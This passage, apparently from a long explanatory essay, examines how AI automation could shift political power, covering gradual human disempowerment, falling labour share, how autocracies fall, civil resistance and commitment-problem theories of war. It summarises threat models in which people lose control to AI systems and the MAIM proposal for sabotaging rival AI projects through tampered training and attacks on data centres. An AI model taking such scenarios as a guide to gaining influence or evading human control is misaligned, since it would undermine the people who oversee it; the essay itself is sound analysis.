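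Drago and Laine don't consider this inevitable. They list regulation, unions, high costs and sceptical investors among the things that could slow it, and they expect robots to take longer than software. They also cite modelling by the economists Korinek and Suh, in which wages plummet if machines eventually take over almost every task, but recover after a sharp fall if some tasks stay out of reach.

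The argument is weakest where it moves from incentives to behaviour. A government that no longer profits from its citizens has lost one reason to look after them, but it may have others, including elections, law and officials' sense of duty. The oil evidence doesn't show that these usually fail to protect citizens.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, set out in six steps how people could also lose influence without anyone planning it:

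1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them on course deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because these systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. If AI does the work, people lose some of both kinds of influence.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful behaviour, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
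5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, as when a company uses its profits to change the law and then makes larger profits.
6. If all of them drift in the same direction, people could lose the ability to command resources or affect what happens, perhaps permanently.

Kulveit and colleagues use a cup of coffee to illustrate the second step. Farmers, scientists, drivers and baristas help supply it, mostly to earn a living, and the customer can pay for it because they also have a job. This works even if nobody cares about the customer. If AI did all of these jobs, money would no longer flow mainly to workers, and businesses would have less reason to produce what workers want.

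Competition would push companies to automate even if their managers had doubts, since close human supervision would slow them down. The law might push them too, because employing a person involves minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes, and few equivalent rules apply to AI. Students might also stop training for jobs they expected to disappear, which would leave employers with fewer skilled people and even more reason to automate.

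In the milder outcome, people have plenty of money but less and less say over the economy. In the worse one, AI systems outbid them for land and energy until they struggle to meet basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues think that even the owners of AI, who keep their power in the intelligence curse, might hand over so many decisions to fast, complex systems that they lose control.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these gradual scenarios, points out that they assume AI will keep advancing without interruption while people lose influence. A public that was getting poorer might well interrupt it. Usefulness is also less closely tied to influence than the argument suggests. Enslaved people did work that their owners could not do without, yet they had almost no say in how they lived. Workers gained influence when they could organise and withdraw their labour. Automation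 threatens that leverage, which many useful people never had.

### Labour's share of income

Labour's share of income is the part paid to workers as wages and benefits rather than to the owners of capital. It should fall if human work is becoming less important to the economy. For US businesses outside farming, it fell from 66.2 percent at the end of 1960 (Phillips, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, 2026) to 52.7 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Productivity and Costs*, 2026). Kulveit and colleagues, who use a measure that covers the whole economy, describe labour's share as having stayed at around 60 percent for over a century.

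AI can't explain most of the fall in labour's share of income. The Boston Fed's *Market Power, Technological Change, and the Post-pandemic Labor Share Decline* (2026) dates one sharp drop to between the late 1990s and the mid-2000s, long before modern AI. Labour's share then held steady for about a decade after the Great Recession and has been falling again since the pandemic, across many industries. The paper finds that technology has played some role in the latest fall, with less evidence that companies have gained market power. In *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026), the economist Gregory Daco says that the recent productivity gains predate AI.

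The worldwide change has been smaller. According to International Labour Organization figures in UN News' *Tech progress, automation, AI, cut workers’ share of wealth* (2024), output per hour rose by 58 percent between 2004 and 2024, while labour income rose by 53 percent.

Workers still receive more than half of American business income, and the total hours they worked did not fall in the third quarter of 2026. Labour's share of that income has dropped by about 13 percentage points since 1960, but political rights have not declined with it. Over the same period, the United States ended most of the legal barriers that had kept Black citizens from voting in the South. A moderate fall in the share evidently doesn't lead to people losing the vote. Nobody knows what would happen if it fell to 20 percent, because no modern democracy has experienced that.

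### Whether voters could protect themselves

Voters who lose their jobs to automation could still elect a government that taxes the owners of AI and shares out the money. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments in rich democracies spend heavily on them, partly because so many of them vote. Acemoglu and Robinson also think that once political parties have formed around a wide electorate, it is hard for any group to shut the others out.

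Elites have sometimes taken the vote back after granting it. France gave all men the vote after the revolution of 1848, but new restrictions in 1850 took it away from 2.8 million of them, and the following year Louis Napoleon seized power in a coup. An elite can also leave the vote in place and make it matter less, as in imperial Germany, where voters could not change the ministers. If the vote was originally a concession to people who might revolt, it would be less secure once they no longer could. It would then depend on courts, parties, habit and the willingness of powerful people to accept losing. Those protections are real, but so far they have existed alongside a public that could strike or riot. Even pensioners, who have no jobs to strike from, live among workers who expect to retire one day.

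Spreading ownership would protect people's incomes more directly. In the example, automation cuts the public's income from work from 40 to 20 and raises the owners' income from 60 to 80. If the public owned a quarter of the companies and machines, it would also receive 20 of the owners' 80, bringing its total income back to 40. But most Americans own too little capital to benefit as income shifts from labor to capital, according to the Goldman Sachs analysis described in Lichtenberg's (2026) *Goldman says the economy is rewarding capital ownership over labor*.

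Kulveit and colleagues object that people could live comfortably on shares or a basic income and still have little influence over the economy. A later government could also stop a basic income. Shares are safer, since seizing them would weaken property rights that the rich also rely on, but they are only as secure as the courts that enforce those rights. Either policy would be easier to win while employers and governments still need people's work.

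How long the public keeps its bargaining power depends on how quickly organisations adopt AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they expect people and organisations to set the pace of that transformation. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years unless regulators find better ways to test drugs. They also see a widening gap between tasks with easily checked answers, where AI has advanced rapidly, and open-ended work. In the team's first tests, expert reviewers rejected research papers produced by AI agents. Their argument builds on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, which compared AI to electricity and the internet.

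Kapoor and colleagues see institutions as a source of stability that needs serious reform, and they think the most neglected defence against the risks of AI is resilience, meaning a society's ability to withstand harm. Their argument is a good reason to doubt that the public will lose its economic importance within a few years. Drago and Laine accept that many of the same obstacles exist but conclude that they would only delay this loss. The delay would still be valuable because it would give voters time to secure ownership, taxes and legal protections before their leverage shrinks.

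But institutions may slow some uses of AI more than others. A hospital has to satisfy regulators, insurers and patients before it lets a machine replace a doctor. Security services face fewer obstacles, and Russia's law on biometric data exempts them. If governments automate repression sooner than companies automate jobs, the public in the example will still earn 40, but the elite will no longer have to offer it anything more.

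## How often entrenched regimes have fallen by violence

More than half of the autocratic regimes that fell between 1946 and 2010 did so without a single death in the final event. Geddes and colleagues recorded how each of the 280 regimes in their catalogue ended and roughly how many people died in the process. At the end of 2010, 57 of the regimes were still in power. The counts for the other 223 appear in *all_gwf_periods*, the documentation for a published version of the data:

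| Deaths when the regime fell | Regimes | Share of falls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 125 | 56% |
| 1 to 25 | 44 | 20% |
| 26 to 1,000 | 26 | 12% |
| More than 1,000 | 28 | 13% |

These counts leave out a good deal of killing because they cover only the event that ended the regime, such as a coup or an uprising, and not the repression before it or any war that followed. Yemen, Ethiopia and Afghanistan all had long civil wars after their monarchies fell. The table also leaves out failed attempts, such as the protests in Iran in January 2026, when the government shot thousands of protesters and survived.

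### Coups, elections and uprisings

Military coups ended 77 of the 223 regimes, or 35 percent. Elections ended 59. The incumbent lost 28 of these elections, and an opponent won the other 31, in which no incumbent ran. Popular uprisings ended 38 regimes and armed rebels 17. The remaining 32 fell in other ways, which include foreign invasion, state collapse and insiders changing the rules, according to the categories listed in *gwf_all*.

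Coups, uprisings and rebellions ended 132 regimes. People died in only 98 regime falls of any kind, so at least 34 of those 132 regimes fell without a death. This fits Singh's finding that officers tend to give up or change sides once they can see who will win.

Coups and uprisings account for just over half of the falls, and an automated army would make both harder. Elections account for only about a quarter, and a ruler who no longer feared a coup or an uprising would have less reason to hold an election he might lose.

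### What replaced the fallen regimes

Most fallen regimes gave way to another autocracy. Fewer than one in five of the falls that Geddes and colleagues call coerced (those through a coup, uprising, rebellion or invasion) led to democracy, compared with nearly three-quarters of those that came through elections or rule changes by insiders. Falls without deaths were also more likely to lead to democracy than violent ones.

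Part of this gap follows from the definitions. A regime counts as losing power through an election only if the election was competitive and the winner took office, and a country where that has happened is already close to being a democracy.

How dictatorships end also varies by type. In a personalist regime, one person controls policy and appointments, and no party or officer corps is strong enough to restrain them. Force ended more than 80 percent of these regimes and more than 60 percent of dominant-party regimes, in which a ruling party shares control. Military regimes, where the leader answers to other officers, more often negotiated their exit, and they were the only type more likely to give way to democracy than to a new autocracy. Personalist rule may weaken the institutions that a democracy needs, in which case a peaceful exit might not have made democracy much more likely. Geddes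 and colleagues did not adjust for such differences, and they say their figures can't prove that peaceful exits cause democracy. Even among personalist regimes that gave way to democracy, about two-thirds fell by force.

The Arab Spring, the wave of uprisings that began in Tunisia in late 2010, was an early test. Based on regime type alone, the data implied a 67 percent chance of democracy in Tunisia and Egypt and a 50 percent chance in Libya and Yemen. Geddes and colleagues warned that force and bloodshed would lower these odds. By 2014 only Tunisia had become a democracy, and *Nonviolent Action Against Democratic Erosion* (Cebul 2025) lists it among the young democracies that have since eroded.

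### Why leaders fight to stay

Rulers have good reason to fear losing power. Among personalist dictators who lost office, 69 percent immediately faced exile, prison or death, compared with 37 percent of leaders in dominant-party regimes. The danger was usually greater when the regime fell along with the leader, because his enemies then decided what happened to him, rather than his former allies.

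A fallen leader's fate also depends on the next government. When a new autocracy took over, 14 percent of the fallen leaders died, 22 percent went to prison, 38 percent went into exile and 27 percent were unharmed. When a democracy took over, 60 percent were unharmed. A new dictator may see the old one as a rival who could return to power.

These odds affect a leader's choice between negotiating and fighting. Suppose that keeping power is worth 100 to him, a safe retirement is worth 40 and punishment is worth nothing. If he negotiates, a democracy follows. If he fights and loses, a new autocracy follows. He should fight if his chance of winning is greater than

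(N − L) ÷ (100 − L)

where N is the value of negotiating and L is the value of fighting and losing. Each is 40 multiplied by his chance of escaping punishment. With the rates that Geddes and colleagues report for each type of regime, the results are:

| Type of regime | Leader unharmed after democracy | Leader unharmed after new autocracy | Fights if his chance of winning is above |
|---|---|---|---|
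| Dominant-party | 80% | 36% | 21% |
| Military | 63% | 37% | 12% |
| Personalist | 36% | 16% | 9% |

A personalist dictator in this example will fight even when his chance of winning is only about 9 percent, because surrender is nearly as dangerous as defeat. If a foreign government could guarantee him a safe retirement, he would fight only if his chance of winning were above 36 percent. Geddes and colleagues similarly suggest that cutting off aid might be enough to move a military or dominant-party regime towards democracy, but that a personalist dictator would probably also need an offer of safe exile.

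A leader who refuses to negotiate, or breaks a deal, makes his opponents more likely to use force, as happened in Libya and Yemen. Other studies have found that dictators who fear punishment are more likely to start wars abroad. But some of the link between punishment and fighting probably exists because a ruler who has killed many people to stay in power gives his successors more reason to punish him.

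### Two centuries of breakdowns

The years after 1945 may not be typical, because they included decolonisation and the Cold War. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) goes back to 1789. Its data, part of the Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) project, cover more than 1,900 regimes in 197 states, colonies and other territories up to 2016.

Coups were the most common way for these regimes to end. Nearly as many ended through what Djuve and colleagues call guided transformations, in which the people in power changed the system themselves, for example by turning a monarchy into a republic. Popular uprisings and civil wars each ended a much smaller share.

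Regime breakdowns came in waves. About a fifth of all regimes broke down in 1848, when revolutions spread across Europe, and almost as large a share broke down in the years just after each world war. Between 1880 and the First World War, only 1 to 5 percent broke down in a typical year, and breakdowns have been fairly rare again since 1995. Coups peaked in the 1960s and 1970s. Uprisings peaked around 1848 and in the 1920s, and by the 2010s they were ending regimes at almost the same rate.

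The V-Dem researchers, Djuve and colleagues, count much smaller changes as changes of regime than Geddes and colleagues do. For the countries and years that both datasets cover, they list 925 regimes, while Geddes and colleagues list 280 autocracies and 207 periods of democracy. Geddes and colleagues treat Iran from 1925 to 1979 as one regime under the shahs. Djuve and colleagues divide it at the Anglo-Soviet invasion of 1941 and the coup of 1953, and they treat the confused weeks between the Shah's flight and the founding of the Islamic Republic as a separate regime. They also count it as a change of regime when a country gives women the vote where only men had it. This low threshold brings in a larger number of peaceful reforms, which helps to explain why guided changes are so common in the data.

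Djuve and colleagues recorded how regimes ended but not how many people died, so nobody can use their data to check whether the 56 percent figure holds before 1946. It may well not, because wars between states ended many regimes in the Napoleonic period and around 1945, and regimes seldom fall in wars without deaths.

### Peaceful and violent campaigns

Both datasets describe how regimes fell, but people deciding whether to challenge a regime also need to know how often challengers fail. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Chenoweth and Stephan, 2011) compares 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, nearly all of which aimed to remove a government, end an occupation or secede. It classes a campaign as nonviolent if it relied mainly on methods such as protests, strikes and boycotts. According to the encyclopedia entry *Erica Chenoweth*, 53 percent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with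 26 percent of the violent ones.

Chenoweth and Stephan's explanation is that more people can take part in a peaceful campaign. Joining a march takes less training and commitment than joining a guerrilla army, and fewer people have moral objections to it. A large and varied crowd can disrupt the economy. Soldiers and officials are also more likely to have relatives and friends in it, and may then change sides. According to cmarmitage's blog post *How Popular Movements Achieve Regime Change*, nearly every nonviolent campaign in the data succeeded if about 3.5 percent of the population took an active and sustained part. Most successful campaigns never got that big.

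A nonviolent campaign can still be deadly, because the label describes what the protesters do and not how the government responds.

Critics have focused on the campaigns missing from the list. Dworschak (2023) makes this criticism in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*. Historians and journalists notice armed rebellions even when they fail, and any campaign that brings down a government, but a peaceful campaign that fails may leave little trace. The political scientist Fabrice Lehoucq found 13 South American campaigns that he thought belonged on the list. Eleven were nonviolent, and only three of those had succeeded. Chenoweth accepted that the list had gaps but replied that Lehoucq may have used different criteria.

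To see how much such gaps matter, Dworschak reran a statistical model from the book that compares campaigns while adjusting for factors such as population, government repression and the number of participants. Of the 134 campaigns in the model, 29 of the 50 nonviolent ones and 23 of the 84 violent ones succeeded. In this model, the advantage of nonviolence only just met a fairly lenient standard of statistical significance. When Dworschak added invented failures that resembled real ones, a single extra failed campaign was enough, on average, to push the result below that standard.

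This is less damaging than it sounds, because one extra failure would lower the nonviolent success rate in the sample only from 58 to 57 percent, still about twice the violent rate. To bring the overall nonviolent rate down from 53 to 26 percent, the researchers would have to have missed slightly more failed nonviolent campaigns than all the nonviolent campaigns they recorded, successful or not. Adjusting for the number of participants also removes part of the effect the book describes, since nonviolence is supposed to work by attracting more people. When Dworschak dropped that adjustment, the result held up better against missing failures.

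Missing campaigns are only one of the problems. In three of the book's eight main models, the printed tables marked the advantage of nonviolence as highly significant, but the marks referred to a joint test of nonviolence and the number of participants. The advantage was not statistically significant on its own. People may also choose peaceful methods where the government is already weak or reluctant to shoot, which would make those methods look more effective than they are. Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, conclude from their own replication that the data give "no clear basis" for a substantial advantage, though they add that this doesn't mean nonviolence backfires.

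Chenoweth and Stephan published an erratum and corrected tables in April 2026. Newer research by Ilker Kalin and colleagues supports the book's main claim. They found that nonviolent movements win more often and more quickly, according to Stockholm University's *Nonviolent Movements Not Only Win — They Win Faster* (2026). None of these critics has shown that violence works better, and the gap in success rates is large enough to take seriously, but it doesn't reliably measure how much a movement would gain by giving up violence.

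### Fewer victories since the 1990s

The success rate of nonviolent campaigns peaked in the 1990s and has fallen since, according to cmarmitage's summary of Chenoweth's later work. *Why Gen-Z Is Rising* (Chenoweth and Cebul, 2026) counts 91 successes among 199 nonviolent campaigns between 1990 and 2020, or 46 percent. Since this includes the successful 1990s, the rate in later years was presumably lower. The Ash Center's *Nonviolent Action Lab*, where both Chenoweth and Cebul work, reports that mass movements demanding democracy have lost about 90 percent of the time since 2010. That figure covers a narrower set of movements and may use a stricter definition of success, so the two can't be combined into a single trend.

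Chenoweth and Cebul also found that campaigns in which young people made up more than half of the front-line participants succeeded 56 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for all others. The campaigns with young majorities tend to face harsher repression, even though they are no more likely to use violence.

The recent youth protests have often been bloody. In July 2024 Bangladesh's government killed hundreds of protesters, which turned so many people against it that Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina fled the country the next month. In Nepal in 2025, rioters took over a peaceful march. Dozens died the next day as a crowd burned down parliament, and the government fell. A crackdown after Tanzania's election in late 2025 killed more than a thousand people. In the categories that Geddes and colleagues use, the falls in Nepal and Bangladesh would both be much deadlier than the median, which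 killed nobody.

Better surveillance is one of several possible reasons for the decline. Many of today's movements have no formal leaders, which makes them quick to organise and hard to suppress, but Chenoweth and Cebul point out that they struggle to restrain violent members or make promises in negotiations. Cebul adds that many movements now face elected leaders who are eroding a democracy but still have real support. In a deeply divided country, voters may dislike what a leader is doing to the courts and still refuse to join the other side. Protesters have still helped delay or reverse erosion in South Korea, Guatemala and Slovakia, but similar movements have struggled or failed in Venezuela, Nicaragua and Hong Kong.

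### Whether great inequality ends only in catastrophe

The historian Walter Scheidel argues in *The Great Leveler* (2017) that large falls in inequality of wealth and income have nearly always come from one of four causes: wars that mobilise whole societies, violent revolutions, the collapse of states and deadly epidemics. In Japan, the share of income going to the richest 1 percent fell from about 20 percent in 1938 to about 6 percent in 1945, as war, inflation and wartime controls destroyed much of the return on capital. The Black Death killed so many workers in the fourteenth century that English labourers could demand much higher wages. The communist revolutions in Russia and China took land and businesses from their owners and killed enormous numbers of people.

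Sweden does not fit Scheidel's argument well. The top 1 percent's share of income there fell from roughly a fifth in the early twentieth century to about 4 percent around 1980, though Sweden fought in neither world war. Scheidel replies that it mobilised for defence and raised taxes under the threat of war. That is a fair point about the 1940s, but the share kept falling for decades afterwards. The economist Daniel Waldenström argues that wealth in Western countries became more equal mainly because ordinary households acquired homes and pensions, and that wartime destruction mattered much less. Inequality also fell in much of Latin America in the 2000s without a major war or revolution, though Scheidel considers that fall modest and doubts that it will last.

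Catastrophes do not always reduce inequality. After the Black Death, landlords in much of eastern Europe tightened their control over peasants instead of paying them more. The economic historian Guido Alfani found that the plague in northern Italy around 1630 brought no lasting reduction in inequality. The outcome depended a great deal on what powerful people did after the disaster.

Scheidel's thesis describes the fastest and largest falls in inequality well, but it is too strong as a claim that only catastrophe can reduce inequality substantially. It is also compatible with the high share of autocracies that fell without deaths, because a regime can fall without its wealth being redistributed. A coup may replace one small group with another and leave everyone's property alone. The Soviet Union ended with few deaths, and inequality in Russia then rose sharply. An entrenched group may therefore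 give up office more peacefully if it expects to keep its money, which matters if AI concentrates both political power and wealth.

### Why the bloody cases stand out

People tend to judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples, and the regime collapses that come to mind are mostly violent. Many people know something about the French and Russian revolutions, but few outside Benin could describe its six changes of regime between 1963 and 1972. This is partly because reporters and historians cover violence more thoroughly than quiet negotiation, as Dworschak notes about the records of protest campaigns.

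Relying on famous cases can lead people to overestimate how often peaceful protesters win, as well as how bloody the fall of a regime usually is. Documentaries show the crowds that brought down a dictator, but even researchers looking for protests that ended after a month have trouble finding them.

But memory is a better guide to which falls caused the most deaths. The 28 bloodiest falls in Geddes and colleagues' data killed at least 28,000 people. The 44 falls with the fewest deaths killed at most 1,100, and the 26 in the middle killed at most 26,000. So the bloodiest 28, an eighth of all the falls, caused more than half of the deaths even on the lowest possible estimate of their share. Their real share is probably far higher, since some of those regimes fell in civil wars that killed many times more than 1,000 people.

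## Why a fast shift in power can lead to fighting

A civil war costs both sides lives and money, so both would have been better off agreeing on the outcome without fighting, including who would govern. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) argues that the central puzzle about war is why wars keep happening despite their costs.

Suppose two states claim the same territory, worth 100. The stronger one has an 80 percent chance of winning all of it in a war, which would do 10 worth of damage to each side. The stronger state can expect 80 − 10 = 70 from fighting, and the weaker one 20 − 10 = 10. Any agreement that gives the stronger state between 70 and 90, and the weaker one the rest, is better for both than a war. That range of 20 equals the combined damage to the two sides, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal.

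Fearon thought that two main things could stop rational leaders from finding such a deal. One is private information. Each side knows more than its opponent about its own strength and determination, and has a reason to exaggerate both. A state with secret weapons can't convince its opponent just by announcing them, because a state without any could make the same announcement. The other is a commitment problem, in which a deal that would suit both sides fails because one side can't trust the other to keep it after becoming stronger. No court can make a powerful state keep its word the way it can enforce a contract between two companies, and a ruler who controls the courts is in much the same position towards his own citizens.

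Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) explains how a deal to avoid war can fail. A side that is weak now but getting stronger must promise an opponent that could defeat it today at least as much, over the coming years, as the opponent could get by fighting. But if power shifts far and fast enough, the growing side will want to break that promise later. The opponent expects this, so it fights while it still has the advantage.

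Powell found this mechanism in three situations that Fearon had described separately. A state may attack because a rival is growing stronger, which scholars call preventive war. It may attack because whoever strikes first gains a large advantage, and the enemy could gain it if the state waits. Or two sides may be bargaining over something that is a source of power, such as Czechoslovakia, with its border fortifications and arms factories, at the Munich conference of 1938.

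### A two-year example

In a simple model, two sides divide a prize worth 1 this year and another worth 1 next year. The rising side makes the offers, and the declining side accepts or fights. If the declining side fights this year, it has probability p of winning both prizes. If it waits until next year, its chance of winning a fight falls to p − d. Fighting in either year does it damage worth c.

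It is easiest to start with next year. The declining side could then expect (p − d) − c from fighting, so the rising side will offer exactly that and no more. This year, the most the rising side can offer is the whole prize. The declining side therefore compares

fighting now: 2p − c

keeping the peace: at most 1 + (p − d) − c

and it fights if p + d is greater than 1. With p = 0.8 and c = 0.1, the size of the shift decides the outcome:

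| Fall in the chance of winning (d) | Value of fighting now | Most that peace can offer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.4 | Fights |
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.6 | Accepts a deal |

In the first row, both sides would do better than in a war if the declining side got 1 this year and 0.55 next year. The declining side would have 1.55 instead of 1.5, and the rising side would have 0.45 instead of 0.3 from a war in which it also lost 0.1. But next year the declining side could get only 0.4 by fighting, so the rising side would give it 0.4 and keep the rest.

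The condition p + d > 1 does not include the cost of fighting, c, because the declining side would face the same cost next year. Raising c from 0.1 to 0.4 would change nothing in the first row. Only a cost above 0.6 would keep the peace, because fighting would then bring in less than this year's prize alone. So even a very destructive war can happen, although a catastrophic one, such as a nuclear war, may be costly enough to deter both sides.

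### Speed and permanence

A longer version of the example separates the speed of a shift from its size. It has four yearly prizes, and the declining side's chance of winning falls from 60 percent to 30 percent. Fighting at the start is worth 4 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 2.3 to that side.

If the whole fall comes after the first year, peace can offer at most 1 + 3 × 0.3 − 0.1 = 1.8, and the declining side fights. If the chance falls by ten points a year instead, the rising side can keep the peace:

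| Year | Declining side's chance of winning | What the rising side pays it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.9 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.7 |
| 3 | 40% | 0.5 |
| 4 | 30% | 0.2 |

The payments add up to 2.3, and in every year the remaining payments are worth as much as a fight would be. The declining side loses as much power as before, but it never has to rely on a promise that the rising side would want to break.

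It also matters how long the new balance of power will last. If a sudden fall of d is followed by n more years at the lower level, the declining side fights when

p + n × d > 1

A side that has an even chance of winning and expects that chance to fall by ten points will accept a deal if only one more year is at stake (the formula gives 0.6), but will fight if ten more years are at stake (1.5). The formula values future income as much as present income, so impatient people would be less inclined to fight than it implies. Lock-in is still the extreme case, because people who expect it have a reason to resist even a small loss.

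The model makes strong assumptions. It assumes that both sides know the odds, that each acts as a single person, and that nobody outside can enforce a promise. The rising side can't borrow against later prizes to make a bigger offer now, and it can't slow its own rise. The model also assumes that a fight settles the matter for good, which real wars often don't do. On this last point, Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) criticise the theory for not explaining how fighting solves the commitment problem unless one side destroys the other.

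Many wars may have started this way. The historian A. J. P. Taylor wrote that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. But leaders who start wars like to call them preventive, and some very large shifts in power have passed without war, as when the United States overtook Britain and when the Soviet Union let go of Eastern Europe. Erik Gartzke argues in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, which makes predicting a particular war rather like predicting a coin toss. The theory is more useful for identifying dangerous situations than for predicting which of them will lead to fighting.

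### Rival states

The most detailed application to AI is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper warns that a state close to a decisive lead in AI could tempt rivals "to act before their window closes".

Hendrycks and colleagues think one state could pull ahead very quickly. If AI systems took over AI research completely and made it ten times faster, a decade of progress would fit into a year. The leading state might then develop weapons that cancelled out its rivals' nuclear deterrents, for example by locating every missile submarine. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a strategic monopoly and expect it could also support an "unshakable totalitarian regime" at home. A rival would have reason to feel threatened even if the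 leading state had no plan to use its advantage, since that state might lose control of the AI.

The precedents come from nuclear weapons. Bertrand Russell, who was usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the American government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Neither attack took place, so these episodes are better evidence that a fast shift in power tempts people to attack than that it leads to war.

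Hendrycks and colleagues believe that the threat of sabotage can keep the peace. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival racing for dominance would first spy on it. It might then secretly tamper with the training of the rival's AI to make the finished system perform badly. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on the power or cooling of data centres, and eventually fire missiles at the data centres, though Hendrycks and colleagues think missiles would probably be unnecessary. A government that expected all this would have little reason to attempt a monopoly. Hendrycks and colleagues say that the leading AI powers are already in this situation. They also recommend that states get better at cyberattacks on dangerous AI projects, so that states would not have to resort to missiles.

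In the two-year example, sabotage would let the declining side try to stop the shift instead of choosing between war and a bad deal. Whether the threat of sabotage prevents the race depends on how much the rivals can see of each other's activities. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* introduces an argument by the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, who observe that the largest and fastest shifts usually come from deliberate decisions, such as building a nuclear bomb, rather than from economic growth. If a rival can reliably detect the decision and threaten to attack, the state has no reason to make it. War becomes likely when the evidence is ambiguous, as it was when the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons that did not exist.

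Evidence about AI projects is likely to be ambiguous. Satellite photographs can show a data centre, but not whether the machines inside are answering customers' questions or automating AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that states would need inspections as well as spies. They suggest that AI inspectors could examine a site's code and report only whether it complied with an agreement, which would protect commercial and military secrets. They also want governments to agree in advance on which acts count as escalation, and to build large data centres far from cities.

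*Against racing to AGI* (2025) focuses more on what happens when the threats fail. It says deterrence could slow both sides down and would be worth pursuing if there were strong evidence that a catastrophe or a decisive lead was close. But it argues that sabotage probably couldn't stop AI progress permanently and could escalate into a military conflict. If developers made their projects very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, missiles would be the only threat left, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable.

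Protecting a data centre can create a commitment problem. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, burying one deep underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one. During those years a rival would know that its chance to stop the project was running out. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommend formal understandings against such fortifications, modelled on the 1972 treaty that limited US and Soviet missile defences.

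Attacks on dangerous technology have had mixed results. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 without starting a war, but Iraq then put more effort into a secret weapons programme. An AI project could also continue in secret after an attack, especially if better software reduced the number of chips it needed. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that both of Fearon's mechanisms, and commitment problems in particular, create a significant risk of a pre-emptive war before any state develops superintelligence. That risk follows from the theory if AI can produce a sudden and lasting military advantage. The claim that it can is an extrapolation, and so far the leading companies' models have stayed within months of one another.

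### A last chance to act

A government that is about to automate its security forces might face a similar problem at home. Its opponents have some chance of winning a revolt while soldiers can still refuse to shoot, but almost none once machines replace those soldiers. The ruler could offer them elections or a share of power, but he could cancel either after the switch. Elites in nineteenth-century Europe made their promises believable by extending the vote, but the vote is a weaker guarantee if people can't defend it later.

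Suppose the opposition has a 30 percent chance of winning now and a 5 percent chance after automation. If only one more year is at stake, p + d is 0.55 and the opposition accepts a deal. If four more years are at stake, p + d is 0.3 + 4 × 0.25 = 1.3, and the opposition revolts even though it will probably lose. People who wrongly believe that their last chance has come may also revolt, and be crushed, when they could safely have waited.

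This part of the argument has the least evidence behind it, because no government has yet automated its security forces. A divided public may well do nothing, because each opponent of the government may wait for others to act first. Automation would also probably arrive in stages, with no clear sign that the last good moment to resist had passed.

Soldiers who expect a ruler to replace them are better placed to act, because they have weapons and a chain of command. The Janissaries, the Ottoman Empire's old infantry, helped depose Sultan Selim III in 1807 after he had built a new army on European lines. They mutinied again in 1826, when Sultan Mahmud II began building another. Mahmud was prepared for the mutiny, and his artillery shelled their barracks. Thousands of them died, and he abolished the corps.

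Generals who expected a robot army to replace them would have a similar motive for a coup, and a ruler who foresaw this would have a motive to automate quietly and remove the generals quickly. But the Janissaries also had commercial privileges to protect, while modern officers can look forward to pensions and civilian careers. A government that guaranteed these might avoid a fight, if the officers believed it would keep paying.

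### Rising and declining elites

Sometimes the group losing power is the one that runs the state. If the owners of AI companies seemed likely to control most of the economy within a few years, ministers, generals and the heads of older industries might decide to act against them first. They could do so without violence, by prosecuting the owners or nationalising their companies. The owners could promise to share their wealth and stay out of politics, but nobody could enforce that promise once the owners were powerful enough.

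Such a conflict can end in a settlement. The Prussian landowners stopped resisting industry after they won the power to block laws they disliked. This veto was more secure than payments from the industrialists, who could have stopped paying, because the landowners could use it themselves.

Timothy Heath, a defence researcher at RAND, notes in *Could Artificial General Intelligence Adoption Start a Civil War in America?* (Small Wars Journal, 2025) that rival factions in poorer democracies sometimes use courts and other public institutions to suppress their opponents. He thinks elites in rich democracies could be increasingly tempted to do the same if AI left more of them competing for fewer positions.

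### Frustrated elites

Heath takes this concern from Peter Turchin, who studies why states break down and explains revolts quite differently from Fearon and Powell. Turchin argues that falling living standards make people angry, but an angry public achieves little without leaders and organisation. "Counter-elites", ambitious people who expected high positions and didn't get them, provide both. He uses the term "elite overproduction" for having more people seeking high positions than there are positions to fill. If 100 law graduates compete for 50 good jobs, 50 are disappointed. If the number of graduates doubles and the number of jobs stays the same, 150 are disappointed, three times as many.

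Turchin thinks lawyers are the most dangerous group in the United States. Robespierre, Lenin and Castro all trained in law, and a law degree is the surest American route to political office for people who aren't very rich. The country had 1.5 lawyers per thousand people in 1970 and 4 by 2010. About a quarter of law graduates' reported starting salaries are near $190,000 and about half are near $60,000, with almost nothing in between. Many graduates owe $160,000 or more. Turchin cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could automate 44 percent of legal work. Earlier machines mostly displaced workers without degrees, who were badly placed to organise. He expects generative AI to cause a huge destabilising shock over roughly a decade.

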